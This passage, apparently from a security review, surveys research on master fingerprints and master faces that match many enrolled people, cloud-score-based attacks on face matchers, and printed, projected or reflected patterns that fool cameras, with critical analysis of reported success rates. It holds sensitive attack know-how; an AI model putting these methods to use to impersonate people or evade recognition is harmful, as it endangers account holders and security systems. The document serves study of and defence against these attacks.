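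They trained one generator on the capacitive collection and another on thumbprints that 5,400 people had rolled in ink on paper. The search used VeriFinger and prints from 360 people, half of the capacitive collection. The best print from the capacitive generator matched 76.67 percent of the other 360 people at an FMR of 1 percent, 22.50 percent at 0.1 percent and 1.11 percent at 0.01 percent. The best print from the generator trained on inked prints matched 78.06, 8.61 and 0.28 percent at the same FMRs.

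If a system allows several attempts, an attacker can try several prints, but prints developed separately tend to match the same people. *Diversity and Novelty MasterPrints* (Charity, Memon and colleagues, 2022) presents two ways to build sets of up to ten prints that match different people. One method removes the people whom earlier prints matched and searches again among the rest. The other rewards each new print for matching a different group from the earlier prints.

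The table shows the percentage of people matched by these attacks on the capacitive collection, all tested with versions of VeriFinger. The first row is calculated. If the matcher's stated FMR holds for these prints, the average match rate for an ordinary print compared with 12 stored prints is at most 12 times the FMR.

| Attack | Prints tried | FMR 1% | FMR 0.1% | FMR 0.01% | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
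| Ordinary print, upper limit | 1 | 12 | 1.2 | 0.12 | calculation |
| MasterPrint template | 1 | 33.4 | 6.6 | 1.9 | Bontrager and colleagues |
| MasterPrint templates | 5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 6.9 | Bontrager and colleagues |
| Templates from the improved search | 5 | about 95 | 47 | 17.5 | Roy and colleagues |
| DeepMasterPrint | 1 | 76.7 | 22.5 | 1.1 | Bontrager and colleagues |
| DeepMasterPrint, repeated in 2022 | 1 | 72.7 | 17.9 | 0.95 | Charity and colleagues |
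| Complementary prints, people removed | up to 10 | 93.7 | 33.1 | 2.5 | Charity and colleagues |
| Complementary prints, new groups rewarded | up to 10 | 96.7 | 40.9 | 2.4 | Charity and colleagues |

The tests used different versions of VeriFinger, from 6.1 in the 2018 work to 12.0 in 2022, so small differences between rows mean little. A phone that allows five attempts would also let an attacker try only half of the ten prints. But two independently built generators gave similar results for a single print, so the effect is unlikely to be peculiar to one network.

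### Why coverage falls so steeply

Lowering the false match rate (FMR) from 0.1 to 0.01 percent makes matches between ordinary strangers ten times rarer, and it cut the share of people the DeepMasterPrint matched by a factor of 20.

A master print works because it has minutiae in places where many people have some of theirs. The best templates from the capacitive collection, for example, had minutiae concentrated around the core of the print, which almost every partial print included. A stricter threshold generally requires more of the print to agree, so a master print matches fewer people. Prints that match it in nearly every detail must also closely resemble one another, and few people's prints are alike enough to do so at a strict threshold.

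The search also has less information to work with when matches are scarce. At the strictest setting, the DeepMasterPrint matched 25 of the 360 people used in the search (6.94 percent) but only 4 of 360 new people (1.11 percent), so it had largely adapted to the people it was developed on. With only four matches, the true rate for new people could easily be half or double the reported one.

Bontrager and colleagues called 0.01 percent an unlikely setting because it would inconvenience genuine users. How realistic the threat is depends on that assumption, since the attack is serious at 0.1 percent, but at 0.01 percent a single DeepMasterPrint opens only about one phone in ninety.

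### Other matchers

An attacker may not know which matcher a device uses, so Bontrager and colleagues tested their prints on two matchers they had not used in the search: Bozorth3, an older open-source program from NIST, and a newer commercial product from Innovatrics. The table gives the percentage of people matched.

| Matcher | Generator trained on | FMR 1% | FMR 0.1% | FMR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
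| Bozorth3 | inked prints | 89.72 | 23.06 | 0 |
| Bozorth3 | capacitive prints | 31.39 | 2.78 | 0 |
| Innovatrics | inked prints | 10.56 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Innovatrics | capacitive prints | 25.28 | 3.61 | 0.83 |

Bontrager and colleagues say the capacitive print is about 30 times better than an average fingerprint on Bozorth3 at the two looser settings. That figure compares the share of people it matched, each with 12 stored prints, to the FMR for a single comparison. An ordinary print also gets 12 chances, so at an FMR of 0.1 percent it could match up to 1.2 percent of people. Compared with that upper limit, the capacitive print is only two to three times better on either matcher. The print from the inked generator did no better on Innovatrics than an ordinary print might. But on Bozorth3 it matched 23.06 percent of people at an FMR of 0.1 percent, while the inked generator's best result at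 that setting on VeriFinger, the matcher used in the search, was 8.61 percent. Bontrager and colleagues suggest that the higher result may be due to Bozorth3's age. A master print can therefore do better or worse on a matcher that wasn't used in the search, and an attacker cannot know which without testing it there.

### Listening for the fingerprint pattern

An attacker can do better with a little information about the victim. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *PrintListener*, got this from the faint sound of a finger sliding over a screen, which a phone's microphone can pick up during a voice or video call. The sound reveals, with some errors, whether the ridges form a left loop, a right loop or a whorl (the three most common patterns), but not the minutiae.

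Prints with the same pattern resemble one another more than prints in general do. In a mixed collection, 8 percent of prints each matched at least 4 percent of the others. Within single patterns, the proportion was about 14 to 25 percent. Zhou and colleagues therefore prepared a separate set of five templates for each pattern, so the attacker needs the recording only to determine which set to use.

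They recorded 180 fingers of 65 volunteers and identified the pattern correctly 88.4 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to about 80 percent on a phone model left out of the training data. All the phones had matte screen protectors, and a glossy one gave a weaker sound.

At a false match rate of 0.01 percent, five attempts matched 27.9 percent of people in the capacitive collection of partial prints and 9.3 percent in a collection of complete prints. The 27.9 percent figure allows for errors in identifying the fingerprint pattern; the paper's conclusion gives 26.5 percent. The success rate was 1.8 times that of ordinary MasterPrints in the same tests for partial prints, and 2.6 times for complete prints.

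The first result looks far stronger than any in the VeriFinger table at that setting, but the sound accounts for only part of the difference. If 27.9 percent is 1.8 times the rate for ordinary MasterPrints, those matched about 15.5 percent of people in this test, more than twice the 6.9 percent that five MasterPrints matched with VeriFinger. Zhou and colleagues used NIST's open-source matcher and set its thresholds separately for each collection. The gain from the sound is well supported, but the overall rate might be much lower on a commercial phone.

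### From image files to phones

The attacks in all these experiments took place in software, which compared a master print or template with stored prints collected from real fingers on real sensors. *PrintListener* used real phones to record the sound, then tested its templates in the same way. None of the experiments made a physical copy of a master print and pressed it against a phone.

Physical fakes can work when they copy a particular person's finger. Zhou and colleagues cite researchers who opened a Samsung Galaxy S6 and a Huawei Honor 7 with printed fingerprint images. Kauba, Debiasi and Uhl (2020) tested physical fakes on five commercial scanners with different sensing technologies, and report that many scanners remain susceptible despite built-in fake-finger detection. But a master print would have to keep its minutiae intact when made into a physical fake and also get past the detection,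 and its success rate after both is unknown.

*BrutePrint* (2023) describes an injection attack on smartphones that bypasses the sensor and gets around the limit on attempts. An attacker with unlimited attempts has much less need for a print that matches many people.

Press coverage in 2017 went further than the experiments. Biometric Update's *Researchers find smartphone fingerprint sensors potentially vulnerable to masterprints* reported Memon's estimate that someone wearing a glove with a MasterPrint on each finger could get into 40 to 50 percent of iPhones within five attempts. The same article said the results came from computer simulations. It also quoted Andy Adler, a biometrics specialist at Carleton University, who thought the problem was almost certainly less worrying than presented but still "pretty darn bad", since even one phone in ten would be good odds for a thief.

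Memon's estimate of 40 to 50 percent matches what five templates later achieved in simulation at an FMR of 0.1 percent. Apple's stated rate for Touch ID, 1 in 50,000 with one enrolled finger, implies a much stricter setting. If a phone stored 12 partial prints per finger, each comparison would need an FMR of about 1 in 600,000 to meet Apple's rate. That is 60 times stricter than the tightest setting in any of the experiments, where coverage was already falling steeply. Apple's figure covers only random strangers, so it does not prove that a master print would fail, but Memon's estimate is not credible for a phone that meets it.

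### Would noise do instead?

The 2014 warning described an attacker presenting white noise in place of a fingerprint. Bontrager and colleagues ran a similar test to check their generator, giving the matchers images of random noise. The matchers found no minutiae in these images, and a matcher that relies on minutiae then has nothing to compare, however loose its threshold. The DeepMasterPrints contained around 20 minutiae each. Some of the prints were visibly distorted, because the search had pushed the generator well beyond the range of inputs it was trained on, but they still had the ridges of a fingerprint.

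This rules out arbitrary noise but not every meaningless pattern. An attacker could search for an image that yields the right minutiae without looking like a fingerprint, much as the 2014 search found striped images that a network classified as digits. None of these experiments tried that, and there would be little reason to, since a realistic print already works on the matcher and is more likely to pass any check that the image shows a finger. Part of the warning has held up for fingerprints, because one artificial input can be accepted as many different people, at least in software with a loose enough threshold.

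## Can one artificial face match many people?

A master face is an artificial face that matches many people. Master fingerprints work largely because a small reader compares only part of a finger, but a camera usually captures the whole face, so master faces need another explanation. *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues, 2021) suggests that they exploit clusters of similar templates in the embedding space. (This lead author is not the Nguyen of the 2014 fooling images.) Training separates people only approximately, and may separate people who weren't in the training data less well, so some regions of the space are crowded. A face whose embedding falls in a crowded region can match many of the people whose templates are nearby.

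### A coverage problem

A face matches every template that lies within the threshold of its embedding. The best master face is therefore the image with the most templates inside that zone. If *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ are the templates of the people in a collection, the attacker wants the image *x* that maximises

Σᵢ **1**[*s*(*f*(*x*), *t*ᵢ) ≥ *τ*],

where **1**[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The sum simply counts the people whom *x* matches. An attacker with several attempts wants a set of faces that together match as many people as possible, and someone who matches two of the faces counts only once.

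As a small example, suppose embeddings are compass directions and two faces match if their directions differ by at most 20 degrees. Eight people have templates at 10, 22, 38, 50, 120, 185, 250 and 285 degrees. Of the 28 possible pairs, three match by mistake (10 with 22, 22 with 38, and 38 with 50), so the false match rate (FMR) is about 11 percent. An artificial face at 30 degrees matches the first four people, half the collection. If the attacker sets those four aside and searches again, a face at 267 degrees matches the people at 250 and 285. The two artificial faces together match 75 percent of the people, while two ordinary faces would match at most about 21 percent on average.

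If the eight people were spaced evenly, 45 degrees apart, no face could match more than one of them. The attack depends on crowding.

A greedy search picks the face that matches the most people, removes those people and repeats. It can miss the best combination of faces, but for a fixed list of candidates, the number of people it covers is always at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63 percent) of the number the best combination would cover.

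### Wolf samples

The idea that one sample can match many people is older than face generators. In *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022) trace it to a classification of users that George Doddington and others drew up for speaker recognition in 1998. "Sheep" match themselves well and other people poorly, "goats" are hard to match at all, "lambs" are easy to impersonate, and "wolves" are good at impersonating others.

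Masashi Une, Akira Otsuka and Hideki Imai turned the wolf into a measure of security in 2007. A wolf sample, as Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues describe it, is an input that the system wrongly accepts as a match for several enrolled people. It need not be a biometric sample at all, so a meaningless pattern could qualify. The wolf attack probability is the success rate of the best such input:

max over *x* of P[*s*(*f*(*x*), *t*) ≥ *τ*],

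where *t* is the template of a randomly chosen enrolled person. The FMR averages the same probability over the faces of ordinary people. A maximum cannot be smaller than an average, so the wolf attack probability is at least as high as the FMR. In the compass example it is 50 percent, against an FMR of 11 percent.

Testers can estimate the false match rate (FMR) by comparing photographs of different people. They can't find the exact wolf attack probability, because they would have to examine every possible input, so a search can only show that the probability is at least a certain value. If a search for master faces fails, a better one may still succeed.

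### The claims of 2021

*Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf, 2021) made the claim that drew the most attention. Its search method was similar to the one for DeepMasterPrints but used StyleGAN, a neural network that generates realistic faces. A second, small network learned during the search to predict which candidates were worth testing.

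The photographs came from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection covering 5,749 people. The search for a single master face used 4,038 of them, and the test used the other 1,711. The table shows the percentage of people matched.

| Matcher | One face, people used in the search | One face, new people | Nine faces, whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dlib | 22.43 | 21.56 | 63.92 |
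| FaceNet | 17.36 | 16.60 | 43.82 |
| SphereFace | 17.51 | 17.60 | 44.15 |

The single faces did almost as well on new people as on those used in the search, so they had not merely adapted to particular individuals. The nine-face results are probably somewhat too high because the search and the test used the same people.

For FaceNet and SphereFace, the researchers set the threshold at an FMR of about 0.1 percent. An ordinary face would match about one person in a thousand there, so the master faces matched roughly 170 times as many. The figure of more than 20 percent comes from Dlib. The researchers used Dlib's recommended threshold and didn't report its FMR, so there is no baseline for that figure.

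These matchers seem to have represented many people's faces close together, in regions that were easy to find. A random search with as many trials as the evolutionary search found a face that matched 9.94 percent of new people on FaceNet. Shmelkin and colleagues concluded that face-based authentication was "extremely vulnerable".

Many of the master faces looked old. Shmelkin and colleagues point out that white men over 60 are common in LFW and their faces vary less than younger men's, so one face can match more of them. Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues also found master faces of elderly men, and of boys with a different matcher. They suspect that matchers are worse at telling one young or elderly face from another because few such faces appear in the training data. Apple warns that false matches on Face ID are more likely among children under 13, which fits this explanation.

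The eight main master faces were all male, but women made up less than a quarter of the two collections used in the search. When the search covered only women, the master faces were female. So the crowded regions a search finds depend partly on whose photographs it uses.

The experiments used much looser thresholds than an FMR of 0.1 percent. In the most successful test on LFW, a master face matched 34.7 percent of people, compared with 3.3 percent for ordinary impostors. The researchers also photographed master faces printed on paper and shown on a laptop screen, and report that these copies generally still matched, but none of the face systems had a liveness check. No fingerprint experiment had tested physical copies of a master print.

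In their tests, the attack worked much less often when the target differed from the system used in the search. They counted an attack as successful if the master face matched more often than ordinary impostors did. When the search used one matcher and one collection, 9 of 12 attacks succeeded against a target with the same matcher and collection. Only 1 of 48 succeeded when the target's matcher had a different design and different training data, and the people came from another collection.

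### Did the attack survive newer matchers?

Terhörst and colleagues tested the master faces both teams had published on six matchers released between 2019 and 2021, including ArcFace, MagFace and two versions of ElasticFace. They used three collections of photographs, including all of LFW. At a false match rate of 0.1 percent, a master face matched between 0.01 and 0.31 percent of people on average, far below the 17 to 22 percent reported in 2021.

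The upper end of that range overstates the master faces' success, because many people had several photographs and counted as matched if any one of them matched. The master faces matched between 0 and 0.21 percent of individual photographs, compared with the 0.1 percent expected of ordinary faces. Their similarity scores were distributed much like those of ordinary strangers, so an attacker would have done about as well with a stranger's photograph.

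The matcher had changed, and a region that is crowded with faces in one matcher's space may not be crowded in another's. The choice of people had little to do with the failure. Both teams had used large parts of LFW in their searches, but their master faces did no better on LFW than on the other two collections.

The published images did not transfer in this experiment, but a new search run on one of the newer matchers might still find master faces for it. In *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks*, Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf (2022) ran such searches on MagFace and two versions of ElasticFace, as well as their original three matchers. Across the six matchers, nine faces covered between 6 and 60 percent of people. The 6 percent figure probably comes from a newer matcher, since nine faces had covered more than 40 percent of people on each of the older ones. If it comes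 from their tests at an FMR of 0.1 percent, it is still well above the 0.9 percent that nine ordinary faces could cover on average.

The same paper extends the attack to matchers that compare the 3D shape of faces. Sets of master faces matched 40 to 50 percent of people on two such systems. The thresholds in those tests balanced false matches against false rejections, a much looser setting than a system guarding against intruders would normally use.

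#### Would a better matcher leave no room?

Terhörst and colleagues also argue that master faces should become less effective as matchers improve. They say that if many people's templates crowd together, the matcher is a poor one and may already match those people with one another, whereas a better matcher would spread their templates out.

To see what an attacker could still do, they imagined a matcher that keeps everyone too far apart to match anyone else. They compared the largest number of people who would fit into the embedding space with the largest number whom one master face could match. In two dimensions, with a strict threshold, a master face could match 12.5 percent of the people in a full space. In three dimensions, the share fell to 7.5 percent. They solved the problem for up to ten dimensions and extrapolated to higher ones. The number of people who fit grows exponentially with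 the dimension, while the number whom one face can match grows roughly with its cube. The share therefore becomes negligible at the 128 or 512 dimensions of real matchers.

The extrapolation is meant only as a guide to orders of magnitude. A larger problem is that it gives the share of all the people who could fit into the space, whereas an attacker cares about the people who are actually enrolled. No system enrols anywhere near enough people to fill a space of 512 dimensions. If their templates occupy only part of it, the empty part does not make them harder to match.

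People in a crowded region don't have to match one another, either. In the compass example, the people at 10 and 50 degrees are too far apart to match, but both match the face at 30. A matcher can have a low FMR and still be vulnerable to master faces, as in the earlier example of templates that share a common direction.

### Buying the same matcher

By 2022, the practical obstacle was that the attacker had to know the target's matcher. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* that the attacker can often pay to use it. Many businesses pay for a cloud face recognition service such as Amazon Rekognition or Tencent Cloud. The providers publicly name some of their customers, and privacy rules may require a business to disclose which service handles its users' faces. Anyone can then open an account with the same provider.

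The account returns a similarity score for any two pictures the attacker uploads, but it gives no access to the business's enrolled faces. The attacker can buy thousands of these scores while preparing the master faces. The target allows only a few attempts and returns only a yes or no for each.

#### Why scores reveal the arrangement of faces

A table of distances between cities is enough to draw a map of them, although the table doesn't show which way is north. Similarity scores work in the same way. Many face matchers scale every embedding to length 1, so the cosine similarity of two faces is just the product *u* · *v* of their embeddings. If some operation *R* rotates or reflects the whole space, every angle stays the same:

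(*Ru*) · (*Rv*) = *u* · *v*.

With enough scores, an attacker can therefore reconstruct how the faces lie relative to one another, except for an unknown rotation or reflection of the entire map. This doesn't matter for a master face, because rotating or reflecting the map doesn't change the distances between points. Crowded regions stay crowded, and a point within the threshold of a hundred templates stays within it.

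The attacker can therefore search for the best points directly in the embedding space. Earlier searches looked only among the faces that a generator produced, and Paik and colleagues consider this one reason those searches did poorly. Finally, to turn a point into a picture, the attack uses a method for reconstructing a face from similarity scores, which two members of the team helped develop in 2024.

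#### What the attack achieved

Paik and colleagues tested Amazon Rekognition's face comparison service and three recent open-source matchers, trained with the ElasticFace, ArcFace and AdaFace methods. They prepared their master faces using pictures of 93,431 people, then tested them on LFW and on one picture each of 10,572 people from CASIA-WebFace. They compared the results with those of an attacker who presents randomly chosen faces the same number of times.

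Against ElasticFace and Amazon, the master faces succeeded 2.03 to 8.17 times as often as the baseline with 5 to 30 attempts at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, and 1.75 to 9.50 times as often at 1 in 100,000. Results for the other two matchers fell slightly outside these ranges. The scores from Amazon cost about $100. To stay within that budget, the researchers skipped a refinement step that had improved the attack on the open-source matchers.

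The table converts the multiples into the percentage of people the attacker could impersonate. It includes the cases that gave the lowest and highest values in each range.

| Matcher and collection | FMR | Attempts | Ordinary faces | Master faces | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace, LFW | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.054 | 0.441 | 8.17 |
| Amazon, LFW | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.098 | 0.199 | 2.03 |
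| Amazon, CASIA-WebFace | 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 0.332 | 1.039 | 3.13 |
| ElasticFace, LFW | 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 0.008 | 0.076 | 9.50 |
| Amazon, LFW | 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.046 | 6.57 |
| Amazon, CASIA-WebFace | 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 1.75 |
| Amazon, CASIA-WebFace | 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 0.045 | 0.153 | 3.40 |
| ArcFace, CASIA-WebFace | 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 0.040 | 0.309 | 7.73 |

The largest multiples, 8.17 and 9.50, both come from five attempts on an open-source matcher. At the stricter setting, the highest success rate on any matcher was 0.309 percent, about 1 person in 320, with 30 attempts. The highest rate on Amazon's service was 0.153 percent, about 1 in 650.

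Some of these increases are based on very few matches. The LFW results differ in steps of about 0.013 percentage points, which implies a test set of roughly 7,700 pictures, so the 0.076 percent behind the 9.50-fold increase is about six pictures. The 1.75-fold increase on CASIA-WebFace corresponds to one or two people. The attack beat the baseline in every combination the researchers report, so the advantage is real, but its size at the strictest setting with five attempts is uncertain.

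The danger to any one person's account is modest. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the highest NIST allows, an attacker making five attempts on Amazon's matcher would impersonate about 1 person in 650 with master faces, compared with about 1 in 2,000 with ordinary faces. None of the tests used a setting as strict as the 1 in 1 million that Apple gives for Face ID.

If a door opens for any enrolled person, the risk grows with the number of people enrolled. If they are a random sample of the population, the earlier formula for repeated comparisons applies, with the master faces' success rate in place of the FMR. With 100 people enrolled, an attacker who gets 30 attempts on Amazon's matcher at an FMR of 1 in 100,000 has a 4.4 percent chance of getting in with ordinary faces and a 14.2 percent chance with master faces. With 1,000 enrolled, the chances are 36 and 78 percent. Even 36 percent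 is unacceptable, so a sensible operator would set a stricter threshold or allow fewer attempts. But an operator who planned only for ordinary faces would not be strict enough. To keep the risk over 30 attempts below 1 percent at the same FMR, the operator could enroll 22 people if attackers used ordinary faces, but only 6 if they used master faces.

#### Without buying the service

Paik and colleagues also prepared master faces on an open-source matcher of their own and tried them on the other systems. On ElasticFace, at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and with 30 attempts, these faces impersonated 1.183 percent of people in LFW and 1.639 percent in CASIA-WebFace, compared with about 0.33 percent for ordinary faces. On Amazon's matcher, they impersonated 0.468 and 0.568 percent, compared with 0.294 and 0.332 percent for ordinary faces. But with only five or ten attempts on LFW, they did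 slightly worse on Amazon's matcher than ordinary faces.

The 2022 conclusion that master faces do not transfer seems to hold for the images published in 2021, but not for every master face. Matchers trained on large collections of faces appear to share some crowded regions. Access to the target's own service usually improves the attack, although in one test with five attempts on Amazon and CASIA-WebFace, the untailored faces did slightly better than the tailored ones (0.189 against 0.158 percent).

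#### Limits and a proposed defence

The success rates apply only to the matcher. The researchers submitted the master faces as image files, used no liveness checks and did not attack any business's live system. In a real attack, the success rate would also depend on the camera and the system's safeguards. Shmelkin and colleagues had suggested animating a master face with deepfake software to get past a liveness check, but left that for later work.

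As a defence, Paik and colleagues propose that cloud services add random noise to the scores they return, because small errors distort the attacker's map. They have not tested this, but their results on Amazon offer some indirect support. Amazon's service returns a confidence value, from which the attacker has to estimate the cosine similarity. The researchers think the resulting errors help explain why the attack gained less there than on the open-source matchers. They also advise businesses to be more careful about revealing whose service they use, though this may conflict with privacy rules that call for disclosure.

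### Does the image have to look like a face?

Master faces look like genuine faces, but their appearance is a poor guide to whom they match. The master faces that Paik and colleagues made for Amazon's matcher look like white men, but they also matched women and people of other ethnicities. The researchers attribute the appearance to the reconstruction method, which relies on a collection of web photographs. White men are often overrepresented in such collections.

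A 2021 experiment by Shmelkin and colleagues came closer to a meaningless pattern. They found nine points in Dlib's embedding space that together lay within the matching threshold of 91.63 percent of the people in LFW, compared with 63.92 percent for their best nine generated pictures. But when they trained a network to turn the nine points into pictures, Dlib's own detector found a face in only two of the pictures, and the most successful one matched about 2 percent of people.

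The cause may be that network, which was small and produced low-resolution pictures. A search that could use any image, like the one that produced the striped "digits" of 2014, might get closer to those points. None of these studies tried such a search, and the resulting image would still have to pass the face detector.

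## Can a worn, printed or projected pattern deceive a security camera?

Most of the master faces were given to the matchers as image files. To fool a security camera, an attacker has to wear a pattern, hold it up or project it, and cannot control exactly how it will look in the camera's picture.

Attackers may also aim to flood the system with false detections so that the real ones get lost. Flooding and impersonation both depend on false positives, which were the subject of the 2014 warning. But much of the recent evidence from real cameras comes from tests of dodging, which mostly depends on the system missing the attacker.

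### From paper or skin to the network

Before a pattern reaches the network, the lens distorts it, the sensor adds noise, and the camera's software adjusts the colours and compresses the picture. Patterns designed without allowing for these steps lose much of their effect, according to *Face De-Identification*, a survey of ways to conceal faces (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026). The pattern also has to keep working as the wearer turns, walks and passes under different lights. The camera captures less detail from farther away, because a face at twice the distance covers only a quarter as many pixels.

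In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues measured how much printing distorts a pattern. When they could alter any pixel of a face in a digital picture, an average change of 1.7 units per pixel fooled a face recognition network every time. But printing a pattern and scanning it back in changed its pixels by an average of 22.9 units, more than 13 times as much, so a pattern that faint would be lost among the printing errors.

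Attackers therefore use bolder patterns and look for one that works across many views. Write *x* for the attacker's face, *r* for the pattern, and *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ for simulated views of the attacker wearing it from different angles or in different light. With *f*, *s* and *t* as before, an impersonator looks for the *r* that maximises

(1/*n*) Σᵢ *s*(*f*(*v*ᵢ(*x*, *r*)), *t*),

the average similarity to the target's template. A dodger minimises the same average with their own template as *t*.

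Suppose one pattern scores 0.9 from the front but 0.1 from four other angles, and another scores 0.5 from all five. A search using only the front view would choose the first pattern. The average scores over all five views are 0.26 and 0.5, so a search using the average would choose the second pattern, which passes a threshold of 0.4 from every angle.

Simulations can overstate how well a pattern works on real faces. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) designed stripes and chevrons that people could paint on their faces to avoid recognition. In one simulation, a chevron pattern cut a network's accuracy to 46.6 percent when its colours were unrestricted, but only to 95.7 percent when they had to come from a fixed palette. The team then tested three patterns on 20 people, taking 1,120 photographs. The patterns had less effect than in the simulations, although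 the simulations generally ranked the patterns and networks in the right order.

### Eyeglass frames

Sharif and colleagues printed patterns for eyeglass frames, and three of them wore the frames in front of a camera. They had full access to the two networks they attacked, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. Both groups included the three wearers. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which the network identified the wearer as the target, first with no threshold and then with one that balanced security against convenience.

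| People the network knew | Wearer | Target | No threshold | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | man, 41 | Milla Jovovich | 87.87 | 48.48 |
| 10 | woman, 24 | male colleague, 24 | 88.00 | 75.00 |
| 10 | man, 24 | Clive Owen | 16.13 | 0 |
| 143 | man, 41 | John Malkovich | 100 | 100 |
| 143 | woman, 24 | Colin Powell | 16.22 | 0 |
| 143 | man, 24 | Carson Daly | 100 | 100 |

With the threshold, four of the six impersonations still worked in about half the pictures or more, and the other two failed completely. The researchers had picked the targets at random, so the differences suggest that some faces are much harder for a given wearer to imitate. An attacker who can pass as any employee can choose the easiest target, though one who needs to be a particular person may find that face too hard to imitate.

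The conditions favoured the attack, as the wearers stood at a fixed distance with neutral expressions in a room without outside windows. Sharif and colleagues thought this realistic for a camera controlling entry inside a building, but they did not test street surveillance, where the attacker may not control the light or the distance.

In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues made more robust eyeglass frames with a neural generator trained on real eyewear designs. They filmed three wearers moving their heads, and each wearer attacked four networks. The share of video frames in which the network named the target ranged from 3 to 100 percent and averaged about 68 percent, compared with 31 percent for the 2016 method. When only video frames that passed the network's threshold were counted, the average was about 37 percent, and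 4 of the 12 impersonations produced no such frames.

Even these figures slightly overstate the attack's success. When an impersonation failed, usually because the printer could not reproduce the colours, the team picked another target at random. They tried 22 targets to obtain the 12 results. When the brightness of the room changed, success rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent for different wearers and targets.

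Sharif and colleagues had also tried to make eyeglass frames with a pattern-producing network and an evolutionary search, the tools used to make the patterned fooling images of 2014, but those attempts had limited success or failed. This is some evidence that abstract patterns don't easily fool a camera, although the frames covered only a small part of the face and had to look like ordinary eyewear. A full sheet of pattern would give the search more area to vary, but it would first have to pass the face detector.

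None of the printed frames was tested on a commercial system. The 2016 team did attack Face++, a commercial recognition service, but with digital pictures of people wearing the frames. They trained the service on the same ten people and tried four impersonations, three times each. All succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the pair. The service returned its three most likely names with confidence scores, which is far more information than an attacker gets from a door that only opens or stays locked. Attackers without such scores have to rely on transfer, where a pattern made to fool one network also fools another. *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition, reports that knowing the design of the target network helps these attackers much more than knowing its training data.

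Projected light can replace printed objects. *Invisible Mask* (2018) describes a small hidden device that shines infrared light onto the attacker's face. People can't see the light, but a camera may pick it up. The researchers report that in over 70 percent of the cases they tried, using a large collection of faces, they found a fooling pattern that infrared light could produce.

### A reflected face

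The newest impersonation attack needs no computed pattern and no knowledge of the network. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, adapted Pepper's ghost, a nineteenth-century stage illusion in which angled glass reflects a figure that seems to float among the actors. In their version, glass between the camera and the attacker reflects a picture of the target's face. If the glass reflects a share *R* of the light, the camera records a mixture:

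picture = (1 − *R*) × attacker + *R* × target.

This attack is closer to holding up a photograph than to using a fooling pattern, because the target's face is in the picture. Fitzsimmons and Czajka claim that it defeats a face recognition system's matcher, liveness check and morph detector at once. A morph is a blend of two people's faces that may match both of them.

They tested it on 100 people and five open-source matchers. A laptop screen showed the attackers' faces too, so the attackers were not physically present. The table gives the results at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 percent.

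| Matcher | Frames accepted as the target (%) | Frames accepted as a third person (%) | Videos with at least one false acceptance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0 | 0.04 | 2 |
| VGG-Face | 2.84 | 0.38 | 19 |
| AdaFace | 5.52 | 0 | 22 |
| buffalo_l | 7.26 | 0 | 27 |
| ArcFace | 0 | 13.46 | 81 |

At an even looser FMR of 5 percent, ArcFace matched 32.75 percent of the attack frames to someone other than the attacker, the largest share for any of the five matchers. But only 6.73 percent of the frames matched the person whose face was in the reflection, while 25.34 percent matched someone in neither picture. Matches of the second kind are little evidence that the illusion works, because even at an FMR of 1 percent, an ordinary stranger compared with 100 people would match one of them on average.

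The matches with the intended target are better evidence. The 7.26 percent for buffalo_l, a recent model, is about seven times what the false match rate (FMR) alone would predict, and it includes frames in which the reflection was faint. But an FMR of 1 percent is a hundred times NIST's limit for login systems, and lowering it from 5 to 1 percent had already reduced ArcFace's matches with the target from 6.73 percent to none.

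The claim about liveness checks is much weaker. At full strength, the reflection attack got past three such checks in 79.5 to 94.5 percent of frames. Fitzsimmons and Czajka used faces on a laptop screen to make the test repeatable, and they argue that living people would give the same results. But a face on a screen is itself a presentation attack that a working check should reject, and these checks passed 89.75 to 95 percent of the frames without a reflection. Two of the three rejected slightly more frames with the reflection than without it.

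The researchers trained four morph detectors, which missed between 16 and 61 percent of the attack frames when set to flag at most 3 percent of genuine pictures. The paper reports results for matching, liveness and morph detection separately, but not the share of frames that passed all three. With buffalo_l, at most 7.26 percent of frames could have passed all three and matched the target. The researchers did not test any commercial system or any camera that measures depth.

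### Avoiding recognition

A commercial camera failed in a dodging test reported in *From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026). Volunteers held a phone displaying a pattern near their mouths. The researchers had no access to the camera's network, so they developed each pattern on three open-source matchers and relied on its effect transferring to the camera. For each method, five people each tried five patterns five times, giving 125 trials.

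The camera failed to identify the person in 56 percent of trials with one version of the pattern and 48 percent with another. Patterns from earlier attacks, shown on the phone in the same way, succeeded in 24 to 28 percent. A blank screen or a random pattern did not prevent recognition, so covering part of the face alone doesn't explain the failures. The researchers tested only five volunteers, so the rate for people in general could be quite different. They counted any answer other than the correct identity as a success, so the results don't show how often the camera misidentified someone as another enrolled person. They told the manufacturer what they found.

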